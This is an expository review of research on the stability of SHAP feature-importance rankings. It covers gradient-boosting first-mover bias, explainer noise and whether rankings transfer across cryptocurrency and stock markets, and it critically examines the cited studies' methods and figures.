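They also list zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem, but two independent features with equal effects still finish in random order, because independent features can be exchanged just as correlated ones can. Correlation changes the size of the gap between them. If we fit a linear model by least squares to n cases, the difference between the two coefficients has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), where σ² is the noise variance. With 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, its standard deviation is 0.045 for independent features and 0.45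 at a correlation of 0.99. An auditor would probably treat coefficients of 1.02 and 0.98 as a tie, but might take 1.22 and 0.78 for a real difference.

### How unevenly different models split the credit

Boosting has to choose one of two nearly duplicate features for its first split. The first tree then removes much of their shared signal from the errors that later trees fit, so the other feature has less left to explain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting concentration of credit "first-mover bias".

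In Caraker and colleagues' model, two features have correlation ρ, so knowing the first leaves only a share 1 − ρ² of the second's variance unexplained. They assume that, out of T splits, T/(2 − ρ²) use the first feature and (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) use the second. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the second. At a correlation of 0.9, about 84 of every 100 splits use the first feature and 16 use the second, a ratio of about 5.3.

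When they trained XGBoost, a popular boosting program, on simulated data and counted the splits, the ratios at high correlations were much lower.

| Ratio of splits | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
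| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

For trees with one split, the corrected formula is 1/(1 − αρ²), with α at about 0.6. The correction has a theoretical basis, because a single yes-or-no test captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. The first feature therefore leaves more of the shared signal behind than the original formula assumes. At a correlation of 0.9, the corrected ratio is 1.95, close to the measured 1.99. The corrected formula fits deeper trees less well. At depth 10, the ratio is already above 2 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance there must have another cause. The original formula's figure of 5.3 is therefore a poor prediction for real boosted trees.

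The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on coefficient size that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Caraker and colleagues assume that it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, which makes the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. The sparse model in Chen and colleagues' gene experiment behaved roughly like this, but the assumption doesn't hold in general. With unlimited data, the Lasso would give x₁ and x₂ in our example equal coefficients, because its objective has only one minimum, which stays the same when the features are swapped. The Lasso drops one of them only when a finite sample happens to favor the other.

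A random forest trains each tree separately on its own resample of the cases, so no tree reduces the signal left for the others. If each of 100 splits is equally likely to use either feature, a typical result is 55 against 45, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 splits, it is about 5,050 against 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. The ratio converges to 1 as long as the sample the trees all draw from doesn't favor one feature. Either feature is still equally likely to rank first, but an auditor can see that the two are nearly tied. Caraker and colleagues derive no general ratio for neural networks.

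### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The impossibility result requires only the Rashomon property, while the result that a fixed order disagrees with half the models also requires symmetry.

The boosting ratio requires much stronger assumptions. The split counts must be as assumed, and importance must be proportional to the number of splits within each model. On a breast cancer dataset, importance per split had a standard deviation of about 35% of its mean for trees with one split, and 66% for trees of depth 6.

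The monograph of May 2026 uses 16 axioms, while the version that Caraker and colleagues describe in their code repository uses 6. Part of the reduction comes from making the split counts a definition instead of an axiom, which doesn't make them more realistic. Lean confirms that the ratio of 5.3 follows from those split counts, but only experiments can show whether XGBoost produces them. The random forest result has no Lean proof.

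### When the effects are unequal

The claim in the paper's abstract that ranking a collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip" is true of symmetric pairs, but many correlated features aren't symmetric.

Suppose feature j is more important than feature k by Δ on average across many trained models, and the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of σ. If the differences are roughly normal, the share of models in which k is more important than j is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 50% when Δ is zero, 16% when Δ equals σ, and 2% when Δ is twice σ. In the least-squares example with 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.99, true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9 would give the wrong order about 33% of the time, and coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 about 1%.

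Caraker and colleagues' simulations with boosted trees support the general pattern. At a correlation of 0.9, features with equal effects swapped ranks in about half of the comparisons, while features with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 never did. How large the difference must be to keep the ranking stable is less clear. When the coefficients differed by 0.2, one set of runs gave a reversal rate of 48% and another gave zero.

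Real data also contain correlated features with a stable order. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important as credit history length, and the order was stable. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.82 changed places only 2% of the time. Still, most of the 77 public datasets surveyed had at least one unstable pair.

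### Why conditional SHAP doesn't help

Conditional SHAP shares credit between correlated features, so it might seem to solve the problem.

For the model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, conditional SHAP gives the two features importances of about 0.81 and 0.80, much closer than the interventional values of 1.20 and 0.40. Both methods still rank x₁ first, and both reverse the order for the equally accurate model 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that if two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph, exchanging them gives an equally good model with their conditional importances exchanged too. An auditor who sees only the ranking, not the values, will miss the near-tie.

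Their experiments don't test this result directly. They used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which they acknowledge does not implement conditional SHAP exactly. When effects were equal, this mode's rankings were about as unstable as those of the default mode.

### Disagreement between identical domains

Suppose our auditor compares two models trained on separate samples from the same Bitcoin market. Both use the same 20 features, and the top two are symmetric near-duplicates. The models will disagree half the time about which feature is most important, even though nothing differs between the domains.

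How serious this looks depends on the measure of agreement. If only the top two features change places, the rank correlation is still 0.998, but the top-1 overlap is 0. If near-duplicates in fifth and sixth place switch, the top-5 overlap falls to 0.67. With five independent pairs of this kind, the two models would agree on the order within all five pairs only once in 32 comparisons.

If the second model is trained on Litecoin data instead, the same disagreements can appear even if the two markets work identically. Agreement can be misleading too, since two models will rank a symmetric pair of features in the same order half the time by chance.

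If we compared the range of importances over each domain's Rashomon set, the result would depend less on which model happened to come out of training. But Fisher and colleagues note that computing their reliance range is still an open problem for complex models such as neural networks, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds that existing importance measures computed for the Rashomon set are unstable.

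A fixed-model comparison avoids retraining variation, but it also carries that model's arbitrary weights into the new domain. If the Bitcoin model happened to learn 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, it will also rank x₁ first on Litecoin, provided the two features vary equally there. The rankings will agree even though x₁ is no more useful than x₂ for predicting either price.

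## Experiments: how much rankings vary when the same data are modelled again

In theory, retraining reverses the order of two interchangeable features about half the time, but hardly ever reverses the order of two features with very different importance. Real datasets contain pairs of both kinds, so we can only learn how stable a whole ranking is by experiment. In the usual experiment, researchers train the same type of model many times on the same data, rank the features each time, and compare the rankings.

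### First-mover bias

Boosted trees may be especially prone to instability because each tree depends on the ones before it. Once the first tree has split on one of several correlated features, all of them are less useful to the second tree. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, the feature used first keeps a small advantage, so the second tree splits on it again. Over hundreds of trees, this feature receives most of the credit. With another random seed, the first tree might have split on a different feature.

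The doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a feature gains a small advantage from being used first. The paper supports it with a simplified example in which boosting fits straight lines instead of trees. The outcome is feature A plus noise, and feature B has a correlation of 0.9 with A. After a first step on A, using A again reduces the error 1.23 times as much as using B. But the ratio was also 1.23 before the first step, because the outcome depends directly on A, while B is only a proxy for A. The example therefore shows that boosting favours the better predictor, regardless of which feature it used first.

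If A and B are equally good, going first is a disadvantage in this simplified model. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step makes only a tenth of the full correction. A step on A removes 10% of A's covariance with the errors but only 9% of B's, so B is the better choice for the second step. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of boosting would alternate between the two. They suggest that real trees behave differently because they split at thresholds, combine several features in one tree, and often choose from a random subset of the features.

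The case for first-mover bias therefore depends on experiments with real trees. In one, the researchers varied the number of trees in a model with a group of five equally important features correlated at 0.9. The top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily with the number of trees. When they spread the same total number of trees over several independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values, the share stayed flat.

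First-mover bias predicts this pattern, but ordinary overfitting could produce a similar one. In any finite sample, one of the five features fits slightly better by luck, and the longer boosting runs, the more closely the model fits that chance difference. The flat line for the independent models doesn't rule this out, because each had fewer trees than the single model and so less opportunity to overfit.

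In the main experiment, the researchers generated 5,000 cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group contributed equally to the outcome, while the groups had different weights. The researchers compared a tuned XGBoost model, the best of 30 candidates, with a large one of about 15,000 trees. To measure stability directly, they repeated everything 50 times with new data and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of repeats.

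| Correlation within groups | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Very large model | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.927 |

The researchers see the large model's lower stability as strong evidence for first-mover bias, since it has the longest chain of dependent trees. But the gap between the two models was already 0.017 when the features were uncorrelated, and only 0.020 at a correlation of 0.9. The large model also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.733 against 0.613. Most of the gap therefore seems to have another cause. The effect of correlation is clearer within each row, where stability falls steadily from a correlation of 0.5 onwards.

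All these figures look high, partly because the groups' weights differ so much that whole groups rarely change places. The top of the ranking was much less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, agreement on the top five features was about 0.55 for the tuned model and 0.43 for the large one.

Stability varied widely across real datasets. Here the researchers kept the data fixed and changed only the seeds, choosing the best of 30 candidates again each time. The tuned model's stability was 0.969 for California housing, 0.840 for superconducting materials, and 0.376 for breast cancer. The breast cancer data have only 30 features, but 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9, because measurements such as the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus nearly determine one another. Choosing from 200 candidates instead of 30 didn't help, as stability was then 0.339.

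### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 reversed order in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least 3 of the 20.

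By this criterion, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. Instability affected 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

With only twenty models, the survey can miss pairs whose rankings sometimes reverse. It has a 32% chance of flagging a pair with a true reversal rate of 10%, a 60% chance at 15%, and a 79% chance at 20%. The researchers therefore call 68% a conservative lower bound and put the true share at 75% to 85%.

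The low power applies to a single pair, but one flagged pair is enough to make a whole dataset count as unstable. A pair with a true rate of 5% shouldn't count, yet the survey has a 7.5% chance of flagging it. With ten such independent pairs, the chance of flagging at least one is 54%. The survey can therefore overcount or undercount unstable datasets, and the 93% figure partly reflects how many pairs were tested. The criterion also ignores where a pair ranks, so features in 60th and 61st place can make a dataset count as unstable even if nobody would read that far down the list.

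Training settings also affected how many datasets had unstable rankings. The researchers tried two other configurations on eight of the datasets. Of these eight, 62% were unstable with the original settings, 50% with deeper trees, and 75% with shallow trees and a higher learning rate.

When XGBoost uses every row and every feature for each tree, the seed has no effect, and 50 models trained with different seeds were identical. An auditor who tests such a model only by changing its seed will therefore miss any dependence of the ranking on which cases happened to be in the training data. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 such models on different random 80% samples of the breast cancer data, 45 pairs of features were unstable. With the usual subsampling and only the seed varying, 67 pairs were unstable.

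### The top, middle and bottom of a ranking

An auditor usually cares most about the few highest-ranked features, and their ranks can be very stable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examined 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, of which 22% defaulted the following month. The researchers trained 100 XGBoost models on 79 features, with identical settings but different seeds. The models predicted almost equally well, each with a probability between 0.774 and 0.781 of scoring a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter.

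The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when they show no overall agreement and 1 when they are all identical. With 100 rankings, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs. W was 0.98 for all 79 features and 0.93 for the order of the top five. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One feature, which indicated whether the customer had used revolving credit in a particular month, ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st. Kendall's W was only 0.34 for six features that the paper describes as having medium importance. But the researchers picked these six because their ranks varied the most, so 0.34 is a result for the worst cases, not for medium-ranked features in general.

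The lowest-ranked features had very stable ranks, which may be partly an artifact. If no tree splits on a feature, TreeSHAP gives it an importance of exactly zero, and sorting software may well put tied features in the same order every time. Any such ties would raise the overall figure of 0.98, even though the order of tied features carries no information about the model.

Even the top features can be unstable in other data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) used bagging, which trains each model in a group on a different resample of the cases. On data from the Framingham heart study, systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others.

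Balfaqih and Arief also changed more than the seed in their freight study. In each of 20 repeats, they made a new split of the 5,964 shipments into training and test data, trained the models, and explained predictions for 100 test shipments. They used Kernel SHAP, which works for any model and estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature subsets.

Over all 47 features, the average rank correlation between repeats was 0.917 for the linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. For the top five features, however, the tree ensembles had the highest average overlap of all the models, at 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests. The baseline neural network's average overlap was 0.38, which corresponds to sharing two or three features out of five.

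The two measures can diverge this much because rank correlation weights each of the 42 less important features as heavily as each of the top five. Suppose two rankings have the same top five in the same order, but the other 42 features are in random order. The top-5 overlap is 1, while the rank correlation averages about 0.29. If instead the top five change places with the next five and everything else stays the same, the rank correlation is 0.99 and the top-5 overlap is 0.

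In the freight data, most of the less important features indicate the destination country. Fourteen of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments, so many of these would rarely appear among 100 explained cases. The tree ensembles gave many features importances near zero, and small random differences determined their order. The linear model has a separate coefficient for each country, which probably helps keep even small importances in a similar order. Kernel SHAP also reproduced the linear model's exact SHAP values almost perfectly, so it added almost no noise.

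The tree ensembles' low rank correlation is mostly harmless for this auditor's purpose. If she wants to know which few features drive the freight decision, the ensembles' top-5 overlap is more informative, and it suggests that one trained ensemble gives a reasonably reliable answer.

### Noise from the explanation itself

Kernel SHAP can give different explanations for the same model and case, because it typically uses a random sample of background cases and, when there are many features, a random sample of feature subsets. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tries to separate this sampling noise from retraining variation by using two seeds. The model seed controls training, and the explainer seed controls the choice of 100 background cases. The researchers tested five types of model on four datasets, varying one seed while holding the other fixed, and compared five explanations of each prediction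 in pairs.

Changing the model seed usually affected rankings more than changing the explainer seed on the two small datasets (392 diabetes patients and 988 German loan applicants), but less on the two large ones (about 45,000 people each). It makes sense that models vary less when they have more training data, but four datasets can't isolate the effect of size. One of the large datasets, which contains credit records, is also unusual because only 6.7% of its borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, so its SHAP values may be small and close together.

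Caraker and colleagues' results for neural networks on the breast cancer data fit the pattern for small datasets. Kernel SHAP noise alone made 11% of feature pairs unstable with 50 background cases and 4% with 200. When they compared 20 separately trained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable.

To judge whether a disagreement is large, *Explanation Multiplicity* compares it with the disagreement that two random models, called null models, would produce. For the SHAP values themselves, it uses a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total of 0.4 at random among the features. On average, about a third of the features get most of that total. For rankings, it uses the Mallows model, which starts from a shared order and multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the setting, for each pair of features the ranking reverses. A disagreement counts as large if it exceeds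 the lowest reference distance across the settings.

Almost no explanations disagreed by the first standard. By the second, the top three features for a neural network called FT-Transformer disagreed in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

However, the thresholds exaggerate this contrast. For the top three features, the threshold is lower than the smallest possible change, so any change exceeds it and the null model makes no difference. The threshold for distances is very lenient. In the large credit dataset, the formula sets it at about 0.125, but explanations from 100 random background cases were on average within 0.01 of those from the full background data.

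The rankings were still unstable. In that dataset, the FT-Transformer's most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons, against 4% and 6% in the two small datasets. Using 1,600 background cases instead of 100 reduced the share of changed top-three sets from 49% to 19%.

Another way to reduce the noise is to replace the background data with a few cluster centers, but this can make explanations differ consistently from those based on the full data. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, 89% of explanations based on cluster centers had a different top three from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% of those based on random background cases. Balfaqih and Arief used 25 cluster centers, so the stability of their rankings doesn't rule out this error.

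### How much of this noise remains with TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP accounts for every subset of features, so it has no noise from sampling subsets. The path-dependent version needs no background cases, so it gives the same SHAP values every time for the same model and case. The interventional version does so only if the auditor keeps the same background cases.

The explainer seed probably mattered so much on the large datasets because it changed the random sample of background cases. Those datasets had eight and ten features, few enough for Kernel SHAP to evaluate every subset. Subset sampling would have added noise only in the German loan data, which had 16 features. Interventional TreeSHAP with 100 random background cases should therefore have much the same problem on the large datasets.

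Sampling noise in the background data should affect a global ranking less than the explanation of a single prediction. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 1 on a normally distributed feature with standard deviation 1. With 100 background cases, the background mean is typically off by about 0.1, which shifts every SHAP value for that feature by the same amount. That is a large error for a patient whose correct value is 0.15. But the feature's global importance, measured as its mean absolute SHAP value, changes only from 0.798 to 0.802, because the shift increases the magnitude of some values and decreases that of others.

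TreeSHAP does nothing to reduce retraining variation.

### From stability to transfer

Our auditor can train a model repeatedly to see how much its rankings vary, and use that variation as a baseline for comparing her Bitcoin and Litecoin models. If she changes only the seed, the baseline is too strict, because the two models have different training cases and their rankings would differ somewhat even if the markets worked identically.

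In the first-mover simulations at a correlation of 0.9, the tuned model's stability was 0.978 when only the model seeds changed and 0.958 when the data changed as well. An auditor who used the first figure as a baseline could mistake ordinary sampling variation for a difference between markets. Across all combinations of seven data samples and seven model seeds, the choice of seed accounted for 41% of the variance in importance and the choice of data for 38%.

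The baseline can also differ between domains. Caraker and colleagues simulated data with 20 correlated pairs of features. The number of unstable pairs rose from 7 when the two outcomes were equally common to all 20 when one was five times as common as the other. In a similar simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. A hospital with rarer outcomes or more missing data may therefore have a less stable ranking than another hospital, even if the disease works the same way in both.

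A ranking can be stable in one domain and still fail to transfer to another. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different laboratories, each hospital's model could rank smoke exposure and the blood test in the same order every time, yet the order would be opposite in the two hospitals. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports a real example. In data from elite leagues, the average rank correlation between seeds was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks, but the study found limited transferability to university football. The models all learned from elite matches, so their agreement couldn't show how university football differed.

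## Comparisons across traded assets

Exchanges record the same quantities for thousands of assets, so researchers can test whether feature rankings transfer by training the same kind of model on each asset and comparing the rankings. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk did this for five cryptocurrencies and found that the models ranked their features in much the same order. Studies of forecasts over longer horizons, and of stocks in different countries, have mostly found less agreement.

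### Five cryptocurrencies

The five assets are perpetual contracts, which follow a coin's price and never expire. The coins are Bitcoin (BTC), Litecoin (LTC), Ethereum Classic (ETC), Enjin Coin (ENJ) and Oasis (ROSE), which ranked 1st, 20th, 40th, 60th and 100th by market value at the start of 2022. The data come from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and cover January 2022 to October 2025 at one-second intervals.

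An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. If the highest offer to buy is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01, the spread (the gap between them) is two cents and the mid-price (their average) is $100. Each model forecasts the change in the mid-price over the next three seconds.

Two of the three kinds of feature that mattered most were the spread, which tends to widen when traders are uncertain, and the imbalance between buyers and sellers. The researchers call this imbalance "order flow imbalance", which usually means the recent surplus of buying over selling, but the top feature in their plots is the imbalance of waiting orders. If traders are waiting to buy 900 coins at the best price and to sell only 100, the next price move will probably be up.

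The remaining kind compares recent trades with the mid-price. Suppose buyers have just paid $100.02 for three coins and $100.06 for a fourth. The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of these trades is $100.03, three cents above the mid-price, so buyers have been paying extra to trade immediately.

Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk trained a separate model for each coin with CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. They used walk-forward validation, training on a stretch of history, skipping a gap to prevent information leakage, testing on the period that followed, and then moving both periods forward in time. They computed SHAP values on held-out data.

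Imbalance, spread and VWAP deviations dominated the rankings across the coins, and the researchers describe the rank correlations between coins as high. They also plotted each feature's SHAP value against the feature itself. For imbalance, the curves looked alike for all the coins. The forecast rose with the surplus of buyers, but more slowly as the surplus became extreme. The sign of the most important effect therefore transferred along with the rankings, unlike in the made-up example of assets A and B.

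The paper doesn't report how much results vary between retraining runs, which is the baseline a refit comparison like this one needs. It does report that the results held when the researchers changed the forecast horizon slightly or switched from their training objective, which favors forecasts that get the direction of large moves right, to squared error. But the second check is weaker than it sounds, because the paper explains elsewhere that squared error was already the training loss and the other measure only decided which candidate model to keep.

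The missing baseline matters less than it would if the models disagreed. Retraining variation usually makes rankings look less alike, so it can't easily explain why five separately trained models agree, though it could explain any remaining differences. An auditor also has no top-k overlap to check, and the researchers compared the curves only by eye.

### Why the rankings might agree

Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk favor the explanation that the same mechanism sets short-term prices in all five coin markets. When buyers outnumber sellers, they use up the cheapest offers and the price rises.

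In *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, Sirignano and Cont (2018) used order books for about 1,000 stocks on NASDAQ, a US exchange, to predict whether the next price move would be up or down. They compared neural networks trained on one stock each with a "universal" network trained on many stocks. In one test, they trained the universal network on 464 stocks and applied it to 25 others. It was more accurate than the network trained on each of those 25 stocks, by 1.45 percentage points on average. Its accuracy on new stocks was still about the same in early 2017, more than 18 months after its training data ended.

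Some of this advantage comes from having more data, since the universal network's lead over the single-stock networks was largest for stocks with little history. But data from other stocks would hardly help if those stocks worked differently, so the result is good evidence that much of the relation is shared across stocks.

Sirignano and Cont measured accuracy, however, so their result isn't direct evidence about feature rankings. Even if a model is accurate for every stock, its features' SHAP rankings can differ between two stocks if the features vary by different amounts in each. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk describe the earlier work as showing consistency across asset classes, but it covered only US stocks.

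The rankings for the five coins might agree for less interesting reasons. The coins traded on the same exchange, under similar rules, over the same years, and every model used the same features. The correlations between features were also similar for all five coins, so much the same features could substitute for one another in each model, and we'd expect the models to rely on similar ones. On an exchange with different fees or traders, the correlations could change, and so could the ranking, even if imbalance still moved prices in the same way.

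Relative units probably explain less of the agreement than the paper suggests. Retrained trees adapt to a change of units, as refitted linear models do. Relative units therefore help mostly because a coin's own price can change severalfold in four years. Sirignano and Cont found that adjusting their data for volatility, price or average spread didn't improve their results.

The study can't separate these explanations because the five coins have so much in common. Adding one asset from a different exchange would be a better test than adding five more from Binance. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk acknowledge the possible effect of the exchange and their reliance on one short horizon and one family of models.

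### The same order with larger effects

The order of the features transferred, but the size of their effects did not. Imbalance had larger SHAP values for coins whose tick, the smallest possible price change, was larger relative to the price.

Suppose two coins both cost about $1, with ticks of $0.0001 and $0.001. Each has a spread of one tick, with 900 coins wanted at the best buying price and 100 offered at the best selling price. A simple estimate of the "true" price averages the two prices, weighting each by the quantity waiting on the opposite side. This estimate is 0.4 ticks above the mid-price, which is 0.004% of the price for the first coin and 0.04% for the second. The same imbalance therefore implies a forecast ten times as large for the coin with the larger tick.

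Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk checked this mechanism with another token, W, which trades in both spot and futures markets. The spot market's tick is ten times as large as the futures market's, so the futures price can indicate where the true price lies within the wider spot spread. The futures price's position within that spread had a correlation of 0.94 with the imbalance of waiting orders in the spot market.

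The mechanism is convincing, but it may not account for all of the difference between the five coins. The SHAP values are in units of return, so a more volatile coin will tend to have larger values for every feature. In the researchers' trading tests, holding Bitcoin had an annual volatility of 45%, compared with 113% for ENJ. Dividing each coin's importances by their total would show whether imbalance became more important relative to the other features or whether all the importances grew in proportion.

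Imbalance already ranks at or near the top for these coins, so the larger effect it has at a coarser tick mainly widens its lead. In another market where imbalance ranked third, the same increase could move it to first. The increase is also in some tension with the paper's remark that the imbalance curves level off at similar heights for coins with very different ticks. The curves may be more similar in shape than in height.

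The same problem with units arises for stock indices. *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025) warns that its SHAP values can't be compared directly across markets because they mostly reflect the level of each index. An index at 30,000 will have larger SHAP values than one at 3,000. Its feature rankings are easier to compare, but the daily high and low prices rank far above every other feature. These prices are close to every other price on the same day in any market, so agreement about them reveals little about how the markets work.

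### The crash of October 2025

On October 10, 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk used the crash to test two simulated trading strategies based on the same forecasts.

The taker strategy accepts offers already in the order book, so it trades at once but pays the spread. The maker strategy posts its own offers to try to earn the spread, but has to wait for someone to accept them. During the crash, the imbalance of orders pushed Bitcoin's forecast far below its normal range. The taker strategy sold, held its position for about 20 seconds instead of the usual one or two, and made a large profit.

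The maker strategy kept offering to buy as the price fell. Other traders kept selling to it, so it accumulated coins that were losing value. Economists call this adverse selection. The people most eager to accept an offer are often those who know it is bad for the person making it. A human market maker would probably have widened the spread between buying and selling prices or stopped trading, but the simulated strategy kept its spread constant. Its forecasts were also extreme, but it had no rule for acting on them.

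The annualized returns over the whole test show how much the outcome depended on the trading strategy as well as the coin.

| Coin | Taker | Maker | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTC | 13% | 293% | 83% |
| LTC | 7% | 10% | 53% |
| ETC | 578% | −7% | −10% |
| ENJ | 406% | −81% | −67% |
| ROSE | 700% | 27% | −71% |

The taker strategy beat buying and holding by a statistically significant margin for ETC, ENJ and ROSE, but the maker strategy did so for none of the coins. Much of the ROSE profit came from the crash. The simulation assumed that orders arrived without delay, which matters a lot for trades that last two seconds.

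Profits differed widely even though the five rankings were similar, and trading on the same forecasting model could produce either a large gain or a heavy loss. An auditor who looked only at the SHAP ranking would miss the maker's fixed spread, because the spread isn't part of the forecasting model.

The crash also provides only limited evidence about transfer, because Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk report forecasts and profits for that day but not a separate SHAP ranking. We therefore don't know whether the features kept their order. The forecast did remain very sensitive to the order book. At about 23:27, someone placed a single large buy order, the forecast jumped, and the taker strategy immediately acted on it. The researchers point out that a manipulator could exploit this sensitivity with an order she never meant to fill. They also worry that if many firms traded on imbalance, their selling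 would create more imbalance and deepen a crash, which is a reason to be uneasy about a ranking that transfers everywhere.

### Cryptocurrencies from day to day

Agreement between coins was much weaker in an earlier study with daily data. Fior, Cagliero and Garza (2022), in *Leveraging Explainable AI to Support Cryptocurrency Investors*, used data from 2011 to 2018 to predict whether each of 21 cryptocurrencies would rise or fall in price the next day. Their features included past prices, standard trading indicators, and blockchain data such as fees and the number of active addresses. They compared the ten most important features for each pair of coins using rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of a list. The importance of individual features varied greatly between coins.

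Several things could explain the difference from the five-coin study. A coin's fees and supply depend on its design, while an order book works in much the same way for every coin. Many trading indicators are also calculated from the same few prices, so a model can easily use one in place of another. The daily data covers far fewer time points, about 2,900 days in eight years compared with about 119 million seconds in the five-coin study's period. We therefore expect the daily rankings to vary more between retrainings, even for two coins that behaved identically.

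Fior and colleagues found stronger agreement when they grouped the features into 18 subcategories or three broad categories. We'd expect this if the models used different but interchangeable features, since replacing one momentum indicator with another leaves the importance of momentum unchanged. But some of the improvement comes simply from having fewer items to rank. Two random orders of three categories are identical one time in six, while two random orders of ten features almost never are.

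### The Chinese stock market

In *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on 13 features to predict which A-shares, the shares of Chinese companies that trade in mainland China, would beat the median return the following month. For each of 55 test months, they trained a model on the previous 60 months. The models' AUC, the probability of scoring a random outperformer above a random underperformer, was 0.547. Guessing would give 0.5, and a small improvement on that is normal for monthly returns.

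They then compared SHAP with ablation, which means removing a group of features, retraining the model, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The table gives each group's share of total SHAP importance and the change in AUC when the group is removed, with ranks in brackets.

| Feature group | Share of SHAP importance | Change in AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum over 3, 6 and 12 months | 27% (1) | −0.0032 (4) |
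| Turnover (how often the shares change hands) | 16.5% (2) | −0.0037 (3) |
| Company size | 16.4% (3) | −0.0092 (1) |
| Profitability | 14.7% (4) | −0.0051 (2) |
| Valuation ratios | 10.7% (5) | +0.0009 (7) |
| Volatility | 7.8% (6) | +0.0004 (6) |
| Last month's return | 6.5% (7) | −0.0015 (5) |

The rank correlation is 0.54. Han and colleagues attribute the gap to substitution. The model uses turnover heavily, but without it, momentum and volatility can supply some of the same information. Nothing else in the data can replace company size. The model predicts slightly better without the valuation ratios, yet they receive a tenth of the SHAP credit because SHAP measures how much a feature moves the forecasts, whether or not it improves them.

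I would not put much weight on the rank correlation of 0.54 alone. With seven groups, it would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the researchers give no margins of error for the changes in AUC. Turnover also only narrowly ranks as the top single feature, with an importance of 0.1091 against 0.1086 for size. The large loss from removing size is the more solid result.

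The broad ranking of feature categories held across industries. Turnover, momentum, volatility and last month's return, which Han and colleagues call behavioral features, received more than half of the SHAP importance in all 50 industry groups, and valuation ratios came last in every one. However, six of the 13 features are behavioral, which raises that category's total. They average just under 10% each, well below the 16.4% for size. Han and colleagues also seem to have trained one model on the whole market and split its explanations by industry, instead of training a model for each industry. If so, this is a fixed-model comparison, and some of the agreement comes from using the same model throughout.

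*Machine learning in the Chinese stock market* (Leippold, Wang and Zhou, 2021), an earlier study of the same market, reached a different ranking. It used about 90 company characteristics and 11 machine learning methods, and measured a feature's importance by the loss of predictive accuracy when that feature was set to zero. Liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade a stock, came first, which fits the high rank of turnover in the later study by Han and colleagues. But company fundamentals and valuation ratios came second, while valuation came last in the later study. The two studies used different features, models and measures of importance, so their disagreement is a reason for caution when comparing published rankings from different countries.

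### Comparisons between countries

Leippold and colleagues compare their feature ranking for China with one from an earlier US study of similar design, in which recent price trends were the most important predictors. The top three US features had an average rank of 41 in China, and the top ten had an average rank of 34. A random order of 90 features would give an average of about 46, so the US ranking helps very little in guessing the Chinese one.

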